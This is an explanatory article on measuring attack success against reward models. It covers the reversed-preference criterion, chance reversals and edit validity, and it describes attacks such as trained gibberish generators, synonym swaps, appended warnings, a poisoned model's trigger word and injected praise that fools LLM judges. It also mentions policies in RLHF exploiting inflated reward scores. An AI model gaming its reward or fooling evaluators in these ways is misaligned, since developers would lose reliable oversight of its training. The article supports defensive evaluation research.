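# How to Decide Whether an Attack on a Reward Model Has Succeeded

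## What is an attack on a reward model, and why is a high score not proof of success?

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt and is trained to predict which responses people prefer. Developers of language models use these scores in place of human judgments, which are expensive to collect. An attack on a reward model is a search for poor responses that it scores highly. Researchers run such attacks to find weaknesses before a language model in training can exploit them. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attack worked, which depends on how they define success. A high score alone does not prove success, because the scale of the scores is arbitrary and the response may simply be good.

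### Training and use

The training data for a reward model consist of pairs. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer, which becomes the "chosen" response; the other becomes the "rejected" one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model and add a small output layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number, R. They then fit these numbers to the annotators' choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

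P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(R(A) − R(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Training tries to minimize a loss, which for each pair of responses is −log sigmoid(R(chosen) − R(rejected)). The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response leads by three points, and 3.05 when the rejected response leads by three. This procedure doesn't determine what score a good answer should have, because annotators only rank the responses and the formula uses only the difference between their scores.

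The scores have two main uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. In best-of-n sampling, an unchanged language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Both procedures will favour a poor response if its score is inflated. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) therefore treat the policy in RLHF as an adversary of the reward model, even though nobody intended an attack.

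Developers do not need a learned reward model when a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a policy can find the flaws in a learned reward model. Open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way, so developers still use reward models for it. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, includes a stage that trains for helpfulness using rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an openly available reward model.

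### The arbitrary zero

Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 0.5. Someone then adds 20 to every score for that prompt, or subtracts 10.

| | R(A) | R(B) | R(A) − R(B) | P(A preferred to B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 20 added | 21.5 | 20.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 10 subtracted | −8.5 | −9.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 |

The constant changes neither the preference nor the training loss. Best-of-n sampling returns A in every row. Reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in the *Rufus-Air* recipe, is also unaffected, because GRPO subtracts from each score the mean score of the responses sampled for the same prompt, which cancels the constant.

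The constant may differ from prompt to prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, write the shifted score as r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where x is the prompt, y the response and c any function of the prompt alone. The shift doesn't change any comparison between responses to the same prompt. Bradley-Terry training does not determine c, so two reward models can agree on every preference and still produce very different scores.

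Some researchers set the zero point of reward scores by convention. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, describes shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0 before reinforcement learning began. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged 0.

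Published reward models do not share a common scoring scale. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) scored GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts with two reward models of the same family. The answers averaged +17.48 under the version built on Llama and +8.12 under the version built on Qwen. For a prompt requesting a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, GPT-5's story received +30.63 from the Llama-based model and +14.38 from the Qwen-based one. The Qwen-based model gave +15.56 to gibberish that an attacking model wrote for the same prompt. The gibberish therefore outscored GPT-5's story under that model, but +15.56 from the Llama-based model would be only about half of what GPT-5's story received.

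Negative scores can be just as misleading. On HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, *Rufus-Air* gives chosen responses an average score of −4.23 and rejected ones −8.41, so a response that scores −4 may well be the better of its pair.

The offset between prompts evidently tracks quality to some degree, although the Bradley-Terry formula does not require it to. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled responses to many prompts, kept the 30 percent with the highest scores, and checked how helpful human annotators had rated them. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the mean score of separate reference responses to the same prompt. For all six reward models in their main test, the responses kept the second time were less helpful, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A raw score is therefore weak evidence about a large pool of responses, but it proves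 nothing about a single suspicious response, because nobody can tell how much of the score comes from the prompt.

### A comparison and a verdict

An attack succeeds when the target reward model, the one under attack, gives a high score to a poor response. The score must be high relative to the target's score for another response to the same prompt, or relative to the scores that ordinary responses to that prompt receive. The judgment that the response is poor must come from a source other than the target, called the ground truth. This may be a stronger reward model, a language model acting as judge, people, or a known correct answer.

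Without the verdict, good answers would count as attacks. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy against a reward model for three times as many steps as gave the best performance, to see whether the extra training would lead it to exploit the reward model. It occasionally did, but often the policy wrote high-quality responses with minor quirks such as excessive formatting, and these were not necessarily worse than the responses of the ordinary model it had started from.

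Gao and colleagues ran an experiment that measured a response's reward score separately from its quality. Human judgments would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they defined quality with a gold model, a stronger reward model that stands in for human values in a simulated experiment. Theirs had 6 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses, marked the response with the higher gold score in each pair as chosen, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the result. They then raised the proxy score by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling and used the gold score to measure actual quality. As optimization went on, the gold score first rose and later fell. The proxy score rose throughout, so anyone who watched it alone would have missed the decline. The gold model is correct by definition in this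 experiment, but elsewhere a gold model can be wrong like any other reward model.

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both requirements for rewards based on rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, and the reward is the fraction of them that a response meets. An attack succeeds when a response earns the full reward and an independent judge confirms a defect that substantially lowers its quality. In one example, the response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but then places it in Asia. It still gets full marks because the rubric covers only the name of the capital. A rubric reward cannot exceed 1, so "full reward" can be defined without a second response. Bradley-Terry scores have no maximum, so a high score must be defined by comparison with other responses.

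The gibberish of Zhang and colleagues passes the comparison when it outscores GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. A reader can easily see that it is a poor response, because repeated scraps of code and mixed languages do not make up a story. The researchers also tested whether the target gives high scores to any text unlike its training data, using sequences of 2,048 random tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Under the Llama-based model these averaged −3.42, and none beat its GPT-5 reference, so the attack had found particular patterns that the target overrates. Most poor responses are less obviously poor than this gibberish, and judging their quality is harder than comparing their scores.

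### Edited responses and responses written from scratch

Some attacks alter an existing response by swapping characters, replacing words or inserting text. Tamber and colleagues take a rejected response and search through as many as 512 rounds of edits for a version that outscores the chosen response. The dataset supplies both the chosen response and the judgment that it is better, which is assumed to hold after the edits. That assumption is safe for scrambled letters, but less safe when a language model proposes plausible replacement words, since enough of those could change what the response asserts.

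In another of their tests, they insert an unrelated sentence into the chosen response and count any increase in score as a success. This test compares the edited response with the original, and the verdict depends on the assumption that an irrelevant sentence never improves an answer.

Other attacks train a language model to write the whole response. Bukharin and colleagues reward the attacking model when the target reward model scores its response above the average for an ordinary model's responses and a second reward model scores it low. Zhang and colleagues train theirs on the target's scores alone, and pass its output through a fixed remapping of the vocabulary that turns sentences into gibberish. These responses have no original to compare them with and no label from an annotator, so the researchers have to choose a comparison and get a new judgment. The choice matters because a GPT-5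 answer may be much harder to outscore than the average response of a small model.

The difference also makes the two kinds of attack harder to compare. Bukharin and colleagues compared their method with two older ones that only alter existing text. Their criterion requires a pair of responses, but the older methods each produce only one altered response, so they paired it with the original response from the ordinary model. The two are close in content, so there is often little difference in quality for the target to misjudge.

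### The contrast with jailbreaking

Attack success rates are more familiar from jailbreaking, the attempt to make a language model comply with a harmful request that it should refuse. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe the judge in such a test as a function J(R; P) that takes one response R and one harmful prompt P and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The judge does not compare the response with any other. A reward model, however, outputs a number on an arbitrary scale, so a score can be too high only relative to other scores.

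Tamber and colleagues see an advantage in this. A chatbot can write an unlimited range of undesirable things, which makes a successful attack on one hard to define, whereas anyone can check whether a rejected response has outscored a chosen one. They are right when the dataset already labels the responses. When an attacking model writes something new, somebody must still decide whether it is poor, which is difficult for the same reasons as judging whether a jailbreak has succeeded.

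In work on jailbreaking, Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate whose meaning depends on the criterion for success, the choice of attack goals, the test conditions and how the study combines separate attempts into one figure. This applies equally to attacks on reward models. If two studies differ on these points, comparing their rates is like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. Both numbers may be correct, but we cannot conclude from them that one treatment is better.

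Any criterion for a successful attack on a reward model involves deciding what to compare the attacking response with, how large a difference to require, who judges the result, and how to count repeated attempts. Researchers may compare the target's score for the attacking response with its score for a chosen response, a GPT-5 answer or the average output of an ordinary model. They may accept any lead, as the standard criterion of a reversed preference does, or require a set distance from the scores of ordinary responses. A gold model, an automatic judge or people may give the verdict. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt, and in one of their attacks on the Qwen-based model, 92.9 percent of the individual responses beat their reference, while 94 percent of the prompts had at least one response that did. The two figures are close because nearly every attempt worked. An attack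 that succeeded exactly once in eight tries on every prompt would score 12.5 percent by the first count and 100 percent by the second.

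## When does a reversed preference count as a successful attack?

An attack meets the standard criterion when it produces two responses to the same prompt that the target reward model and the ground truth rank in opposite orders. Bukharin and colleagues write the condition for a prompt x and responses y1 and y2 as:

R_target(x, y1) > R_target(x, y2) while R_gold(x, y1) < R_gold(x, y2)

The target scores y1 higher, although y2 is better. R_gold is the score a response would get under human values. In a simulated experiment, a gold model provides this score. In tests on published reward models, a language model or human annotators compare the two responses instead. Both inequalities are strict, so a pair of equally good responses never counts as a success, however far apart the target scores them.

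The condition can be met without an attacker, because reward models misrank many ordinary pairs. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a study of reversals caused by small edits, includes a test of the Llama-based Skywork model that Zhang and colleagues attacked with gibberish. The model agreed with the human label on only 61.9 percent of 2,312 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. If the labels are right, the other 38.1 percent were reversed preferences before any edits. Similar responses can also switch ranks by chance, so a reversal is evidence of a successful attack only if there is some reason to think the attack caused it.

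### How Adv-RM finds and pairs its responses

Bukharin and colleagues call their method of training an attacking model Adv-RM. The training needs some sign of poor quality for every response, and human judgments would be too expensive, so the method uses a second reward model. Two reward models tend to disagree most about text unlike anything in their training data, and such text is often poor. The attacking policy receives this reward for a response y:

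R1(x, y) − λ R2(x, y) if R1(x, y) > T(x), and R1(x, y) − C otherwise

R1 is the target, R2 is the second reward model, and T(x) is the target's average score for an ordinary model's responses to the prompt. The constant C ensures that a response scoring below this average always gets a lower reward than one scoring above it. The researchers rescaled both models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for the weight λ. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1 from the target and −2 from the second model gets a reward of 21, while a response that scores 2 from both gets −18. The large weight matters because a policy rewarded for disagreement alone could settle on responses that both models score highly, but one scores higher than the other. After training, the researchers kept only responses that the target scored above T(x) and whose disagreement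 was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.

Disagreement between the two reward models is an imperfect sign of poor quality. In a simulated test, its correlation with the gold score was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among the attacking policy's responses, so only large disagreements are of much use as evidence. The method will also miss a poor response that both reward models overrate. The second model therefore only guides the search, and a separate gold model, judge or group of annotators determines whether the attack has worked.

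The criterion compares two responses, so each attacking response must be paired with another. When Bukharin and colleagues turn their attacks into training data, they pair each attacking response with an ordinary one whose target score is above average, to avoid presenting a bad answer as the better one. For the two older attacks, TextFooler and StyleAdv, the other response is the original. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, and StyleAdv rewrites a response in a style such as Shakespearean English or Biblical prose.

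This pairing puts the older attacks at a disadvantage. Their edits are supposed to preserve meaning, but when the edited response is compared with the original, an edit succeeds only if it makes the response worse. An edit that raised the target's score by ten points without changing the response's quality would count as a failure, even though it exposes an obvious flaw in the target.

### Rules that reuse existing labels

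Tamber and colleagues took their labels from RewardBench 2, a public test set for reward models, using prompts with one chosen and three rejected responses each. They discarded any prompt on which one of the reward models in their study already scored a rejected response above the chosen one, and sampled 100 of those that remained. In symbols, their two rules for success are:

- for character and word swaps: R_target(edited rejected response) > R_target(chosen response)
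- for inserted sentences: R_target(edited chosen response) > R_target(original chosen response)

An edit to a rejected response succeeds only if it closes the whole gap in score to the chosen response, while an inserted sentence has to add only a hundredth of a point. For a reward model without any special training against attacks, word swaps proposed by a language model succeeded on 99.3 percent of the rejected responses, and 2.33 percent of the inserted sentences raised the score. These rates do not show that the model resists insertion better, because the swaps came from a long search for whatever raised the score and each inserted sentence was a single random try.

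*Preference Instability in Reward Models* has a more demanding definition. Let h be the true human reward, w the winning response of a pair, l the losing one, and w′ and l′ the same responses after an edit. The target's preference is unstable if an edit exists that keeps the substance of the responses and satisfies all of the following:

h(w) > h(l) and h(w′) > h(l′)

R_target(w) > R_target(l) but R_target(w′) < R_target(l′)

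People must prefer the same response before and after the edit, but the target must change from ranking the pair correctly to ranking it incorrectly. The two conditions on the edited pair are the standard criterion, with l′ as y1 and w′ as y2. The conditions on the original pair link the reversal to the edit by excluding pairs that the target already ranked incorrectly.

The researchers searched for such edits in three ways. First, they found the five tokens in each response to which the target's score was most sensitive, had GPT-4o paraphrase the text at those places, and repeated this up to 15 times. Second, they appended a warning to the winning response and an endorsement to the losing one, trying five matched pairs of phrases in order until one reversed the preference. Third, they inserted a trigger word into the prompt of a reward model whose training data had been poisoned.

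Paraphrasing reversed 41.0 percent of the HH-RLHF pairs that the Llama-based Skywork model had ranked correctly, and the appended phrases reversed 36.0 percent. On TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions, paraphrasing reversed 63.1 percent of the correctly ranked pairs and the appended phrases reversed 85.0 percent. The model had ranked only 28.4 percent of the TruthfulQA pairs correctly before the attacks, so 85.0 percent of those is about a quarter of all the pairs.

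### One pair under the three rules

Suppose somebody asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. The chosen response is "Boil it for ten minutes." The rejected response is "Boil it for three minutes, cool it in iced water and peel it from the wide end", which is more helpful apart from the wrong time. The target scores the chosen response 4.0 and the rejected one 2.5, and their ground-truth scores are 6 and 3. The table applies the rules to four invented edits.

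| Edit | Target scores (chosen, rejected) | True scores (chosen, rejected) | Standard criterion | Tamber and colleagues | Preference instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspell the rejected response | 4.0, 4.6 | 6, 2 | Success | Success | Success |
| Change "three" to "ten" in the rejected response | 4.0, 4.6 | 6, 8 | Failure | Success | Failure |
| Insert a sentence about trains into the chosen response | 4.1, 2.5 | 5, 3 | Success against the original | Success | Failure |
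| Append a warning to the chosen response and an endorsement to the rejected one | 2.9, 3.1 | 5, 2 | Success | Failure | Success |

Changing "three" to "ten" corrects the rejected response, so the target reward model is right to prefer it. Under Tamber and colleagues' rule, the edit still counts as a successful attack because the text keeps its "rejected" label. The definition of preference instability excludes this case, but only if someone checks the true ranking after the edit.

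The sentence about trains raises the target's score by 0.1 and lowers the true score by 1, so the edited response meets the standard criterion when compared with the original chosen response. It is not a case of preference instability, because the target still ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. With the warning and the endorsement, the target reverses its ranking of the edited pair. However, Tamber and colleagues compare the rejected response with the unedited chosen response, and the rejected response scores lower, at 3.1 against 4.0.

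Whether an attack succeeds can also depend on which response the altered text is compared with. The misspelled response has a target score 0.6 higher than the chosen response's and is clearly worse, so it succeeds. Bukharin and colleagues compare TextFooler's output with the original text instead. In that comparison, the misspelled response succeeds only because the misspellings lower its true quality by a point. If its ground-truth score had stayed at 3, it would have failed with the same text and target score.

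### Do edits leave quality unchanged?

The standard criterion doesn't depend on this assumption if someone judges the finished pair, as in the study by Bukharin and colleagues. The other two rules depend on it to different degrees. Tamber and colleagues' swap attacks edit only the rejected response, so the label stays correct if the edit makes that response worse. The rule for swaps fails only when an edit makes the rejected response better than the chosen one, which is most likely with word swaps proposed by a language model.

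In one example from Tamber and colleagues, the prompt requests a guide to building a generator of racial slurs. The chosen response refuses, and the rejected response complies in eight steps. After 195 word swaps in the last three steps, the rejected response outscores the refusal. The edited part now advises making the generator "almost useless" and ends by stating that generating racist content is illegal. The first five steps are intact, so the response is probably still worse than a refusal, but the edits have made it more like one, and some of the increase in its score is deserved. Tamber and colleagues concede that many single word swaps may be valid in context, so a small rise in score means little. They report no human check of the edited responses.

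Their other attack edits the chosen response, but the assumption behind it, that an irrelevant sentence never improves an answer, is hard to dispute.

The risk is greater in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, which also rewords the winning response or adds a warning to it. Either change could make that response the worse of the two. The paper's definition requires that people still prefer the response after the change, but the study describes no human check of this. For paraphrases, it relies on an instruction to GPT-4o to preserve the meaning. In one example, a user says that drinking makes them feel better, and the winning response gently suggests other ways of coping with stress. The paraphrase opens with "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to". The advice is the same, but an annotator comparing two responses for harmlessness could reasonably object to the tone.

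The appended warnings are an even more doubtful case. One warning is that the response "is potentially unsafe and violates recommended guidelines". On a factual question this probably doesn't change the ranking, since a correct date with a baseless warning is still more useful than a wrong date with a baseless endorsement. On the harmlessness pairs the two responses may be close in quality, and adding a warning to the better one may really make it the worse one. The 36.0 percent reversal rate on HH-RLHF is therefore weaker evidence of a successful attack than the 85.0 percent on TruthfulQA. A test that appended only the endorsement, and only to the losing response, would avoid this problem, because an endorsement does not make a bad answer better. The trigger word also avoids it, because it changes neither response. It reversed 92.5 percent of the poisoned model's correct rankings on HH-RLHF.

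Researchers who attacked text classifiers had the same problem years earlier. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. One was TextFooler, which Bukharin and colleagues later used for comparison. In one of its reported successes, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's answer switched from positive to negative, but a human might well read the altered review as negative too.

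Morris and colleagues asked people whether edits made by two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved the meaning of the text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers had proposed 4 as the minimum for a valid edit, but TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70. They then tightened TextFooler's limits on word and sentence similarity until people on average roughly agreed that its edits preserved the meaning, and added a grammar checker.

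| Dataset | Meaning preserved, before | Meaning preserved, after | Success rate, before | Success rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Movie Review | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The fall shows how much of a success rate can come from lenient rules about edits. It doesn't prove that most of the original successes were invalid, because tighter limits also exclude some good substitutions. The grammar checker had little effect. Removing it raised the rate on Movie Review only from 10.6 to 11.6 percent, whereas removing the limit on word similarity raised it to 52.9 percent.

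Lenient rules had also misled researchers about which attack was better. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but when Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, GeneticAttack's succeeded more often. Its success rate was 12.0 percent against TextFooler's 10.6 percent under the strict limits, and 95.0 against 91.1 percent under the loose ones.

Later studies also found problems with the edits. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) found that crowdworkers generally did not think the substituted words preserved the meaning, contrary to what the papers proposing the attacks had suggested. It attributes the difference mainly to how researchers displayed the text and worded the question. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found that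 a large fraction of the words substituted by four widely used methods are ungrammatical or change the meaning.

A paraphrase that preserves a response's meaning can still be better or worse than the original, because quality also depends on tone, clarity and spelling. Preserving the meaning is therefore not sufficient for a reversed preference to count as a successful attack on a reward model. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

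*EST-PRM* (2026), a recent study of process reward models, which score the individual steps of a chain of reasoning, does check the edits. Three expert annotators examined 500 attacked chains without knowing the type of attack or the model's scores. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For attacks that pad a solution with extra steps, 99.2 percent of the chains kept the same final answer and 96.4 percent kept valid reasoning. *EST-PRM* removed invalid chains from the final evaluation, which left 4,687 of 5,000. Such a check is easier in mathematics because numerical answers can be compared directly.

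*JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark of altered questions with known answers, kept 5,586 of 7,802 candidates after review. The review was needed because the generator sometimes added a fact that changed the correct answer. A language model first voted on whether the reference answer still held, but it was lenient, so every edit that fooled any of the tested models then went through a stricter review. An edit that failed the stricter review was removed only if a language model from another provider agreed. Applying the stricter review to edits that fooled a model is sensible, because an invalid edit inflates the success rate only if it counts as a success.

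Lighter checks are also common. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), a language model filters out altered solutions that are no longer equivalent to the original, and the researchers inspect by hand any pair whose score changes by more than 0.5. *reWordBench* (2025), which tests reward models on reworded inputs, acknowledges that its machine-made paraphrases are not strictly guaranteed to be equivalent to the originals and cites only small-scale manual checks.

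Another way around the problem is to make the response worse on purpose. For the benchmark in *HARVE* (2026), GPT-5-mini rewrote good responses to add one flaw to each while keeping its length and structure. If the target scores the flawed version higher, the pair meets the standard criterion. This assumes that the flaw makes the response worse, which is easier to verify than that a long series of edits has changed nothing.

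### The size of the reversal and the quality of the response

Each reversal counts as one success, regardless of the size of the target's error. For the story about a girl and her dog, the Llama-based model scored the gibberish of Zhang and colleagues at 43.75, which is 13.12 points higher than GPT-5's story. The Qwen-based model scored the gibberish written to attack it only 1.18 points higher than the story. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the Llama-based model's scores imply a probability above 0.9999 that the gibberish is the preferred response, and the Qwen-based model's scores imply 0.76.

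The same loss of detail affects failures. Another of Zhang and colleagues' attacks on the Llama-based model produced gibberish that scored above +30 on average at 2,048 tokens, but only about +7 when cut to 1,792. GPT-5's answers average +17.48, well above that, so most of the shortened texts would presumably fail. Yet +7 is still about ten points above the model's score for random tokens, and a mediocre answer to the same prompt might well score below +7. The model overrates the shortened gibberish too, but a comparison with GPT-5's answers is too demanding to show it.

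The criterion requires only that y1 be truly worse than y2, however small the gap. If y2 is excellent, y1 may still be very good. For example, a policy that has learned to use too many headings can meet the criterion whenever the judge slightly prefers the plainer version, even though its answers would do little harm. If y2 is nearly useless, y1 may be only slightly worse. On a true scale from 0 to 10, the pairs (8.9, 9.0), (1.0, 9.0) and (1.0, 1.1) all count equally once the target prefers the first response in each, but only the second pair shows the target preferring a terrible response to a good one.

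The gibberish attacks do not have this weakness, because any reader can see that the text is worthless. For readable responses, the criterion has to include poor quality. Yang and colleagues do this for rubrics by requiring a substantial defect, but they let the judge decide what counts as substantial. Bukharin and colleagues set a numerical limit in their simulated experiments, where the strict criterion requires a gold score far below the average for ordinary responses.

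## How often do reversals happen by chance?

The target reward model and the ground truth can rank two similar responses in opposite orders without any attack. Bukharin and colleagues noticed that pairs of similar responses in their simulated experiments sometimes met the standard criterion by chance. The gold model in those experiments gives every response a numerical score, so ties are rare. If the target scores y1 higher by 0.01 and the gold model scores y2 higher by 0.01, the pair counts as a success. How often this happens depends on how large the true difference in quality is relative to the errors in the scores.

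### A model of chance reversals

Let q be the true difference in quality between y1 and y2, positive when y1 is better. Neither scorer measures q exactly, so each one's difference in scores contains an error:

target's difference = q + e_T

ground truth's difference = q + e_G

Suppose that, over many pairs, q and the two errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Let s be the standard deviation of q, and n that of each error. The correlation between the two differences is then:

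r = s² / (s² + n²)

The two scorers disagree about a pair when their differences have opposite signs. The probability of this is:

P(opposite signs) = arccos(r) / π

This result is Sheppard's formula, and *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives a short geometric proof. Rescaling both differences to a standard deviation of 1 doesn't change their signs. We can then write the target's difference as g and the ground truth's as r·g + √(1 − r²)·g′, where g and g′ are independent standard normal numbers and r is the correlation between the two differences. The pair (g, g′) is a point in the plane, and every direction from the origin is equally likely. The target's difference is positive on one side of a line through the origin, and the ground truth's is positive on one side of a second line through the origin, at an angle of arccos(r) to the first. The signs differ when the point falls in either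 of two opposite wedges between the lines. These wedges take up 2·arccos(r) of the full 2π, so the signs differ with probability arccos(r)/π.

| Spread of true differences (s) relative to noise (n) | r | Chance reversal, given that the target prefers y1 | Chance reversal without that condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 0.9 | 14% | 7% |
| 2 to 1 | 0.8 | 20% | 10% |
| 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 33% | 17% |
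| No true difference | 0 | 50% | 25% |

The last two columns differ because the standard criterion counts a disagreement only when the target prefers y1, the attacking response. If nothing is known about the pair, half of all disagreements go that way, so the rate is arccos(r) / 2π. But attacks usually produce a response the target is already known to prefer. For TextFooler, Bukharin and colleagues generated dozens of altered versions of each response and kept those that raised the target's score most. The target prefers y1 in half of all pairs, so restricting the count to those pairs doubles the rate to arccos(r) / π.

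As the true differences shrink relative to the noise, r falls towards zero. When they are half the size of the noise, r is 0.2 and the chance rate is 44 percent. When an edit leaves quality unchanged, the ground truth is equally likely to rank either version higher, so the attack can appear to succeed half the time.

In a simulated experiment with a gold model, only the target has an error, so the correlation is s / √(s² + n²). When the true difference and the noise are equal in size, the chance rate is 25 percent instead of 33. The rate still rises to 50 percent as the true difference shrinks to zero.

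In that simulation, TextFooler met the standard criterion on 18.8 percent of the test prompts but never met the strict one. The formula gives the same rate at r = 0.83, so scoring noise alone could account for it. Another comparison method pairs a response with one written for a different prompt. The two usually differ greatly in quality, and the method produced no reversals on 128 prompts.

### Disagreement between ordinary scorers

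Noise in the ground truth alone can produce reversals, even if the target makes no mistakes. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that annotators label a pair correctly half the time when the responses are equally good, and more often as the true difference grows. In their worked example, one language model writes both responses, and quality is normally distributed. The share of correct labels depends on the variance in quality multiplied by the square of a number representing the annotators' ability. Annotators label 67.5 percent of pairs correctly when this product is 1, and 84.3 percent when it is 10. A perfect target would therefore seem to reverse 32.5 percent of the pairs in the first case and 15.7 percent in the second.

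Published reward models also often disagree with one another. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how different models ranked 7,350 items from a website where people vote on things such as "Bike lane" and "Sliced bread". Kendall's tau, the share of item pairs that two models rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, averaged 0.55. Ignoring ties, this means that two models rank 22.5 percent of pairs in opposite orders on average, which corresponds to r = 0.76 in the formula. The items averaged only about two words, so the figure may not hold for full responses. Even so, many reversals could appear without any attack if a second reward model is used as the ground truth.

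### Where the model can mislead

When two responses are similar, the noise may shrink along with the difference in quality, so r need not approach zero. If the responses differ by only one word, much of the target's error is common to both and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If an edit is so small that it cuts both s and n to a tenth, r and the chance rate stay the same. The coin-toss result applies to pairs that are close in quality but still get noticeably different errors, such as two equally good answers written separately.

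The errors may also be correlated. Two reward models trained on similar data could both overrate long responses, for example. If the errors have correlation c, the formula for r becomes:

r = (s² + c·n²) / (s² + n²)

With c = 0.5 and no true difference in quality, r is 0.5 and reversals happen by chance 33 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. But shared errors also hide real failures, because a poor response that both models overrate never produces a reversal.

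The assumption that neither response is better on average is doubtful for edited text, because clumsy synonyms tend to make a response worse. The target will then score fewer of the edited versions above the originals, but a larger share of those will really be worse. Some of these reversals occur because ordinary noise happened to raise the score of a bad edit. In such a pair the ground truth is correct and the target has made an error, but one such error is little evidence of a weakness that an attacker could find again.

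### Margins and ties

Requiring a minimum margin makes chance reversals less common because it excludes the pairs that the ground truth scores most closely. Suppose that, when the target scores y1 higher, a reversal counts only if the ground truth scores y2 higher by at least one standard deviation of its score differences. Under the model above, the chance rate then falls from 20 to about 1 percent at r = 0.8, from 33 to 6 percent at r = 0.5, and from 50 to 16 percent at r = 0.

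The margin has to apply to the ground truth. When r is zero, a large lead in the target's score does not predict which response is better, so y2 is still better according to the ground truth half the time.

It is better to base the margin on the spread of scores among ordinary responses, as the strict criterion does, than on the standard deviation of scores in the pairs under test. If those pairs are all nearly identical, the standard deviation will be tiny, and so will the margin. Any margin also excludes some real but small errors by the target, so a low reversal rate under a wide margin does not mean that the target ranks close pairs well.

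People can express a margin in words. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use stored memories, participants compared two responses on a five-point scale: either one "much better", either one "slightly better", or "about the same". Ten of them repeated their judgments three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. The researchers tested models only on the "much better" judgments because the "slightly better" ones were too inconsistent. If people often fail to repeat their choices, a reward model's reversal of a single slight preference is weak evidence of an attack.

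Bukharin and colleagues gave their four human annotators a "similar quality" option and did not tell them which method had produced which response. The option removes many of the pairs in which a forced choice would be a guess, but only if annotators use it when they are unsure.

As a different safeguard, their automatic judges saw each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times. A judge that always picks the first response therefore can't produce a reversal. But a judge that guesses at random each time would still prefer y2 twice on a quarter of the pairs, so the rule only cuts the chance rate from 50 to 25 percent.

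*Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the order of responses can matter. The researchers attacked automatic judges by adding text to a response. One attack added a handwritten sentence praising the response. With Mistral-7B as the judge, on questions from the LLMBar test set, it succeeded in 18.8 percent of trials, but in only 0.2 percent when the judge had to choose the attacking response in both orders. The success rate of the researchers' own attack, which searches for effective text, fell only from 93.2 to 86.6 percent. The order of presentation cannot affect a reward model that scores each response separately, but it can affect the automatic judge that decides whether an attack on the reward model worked.

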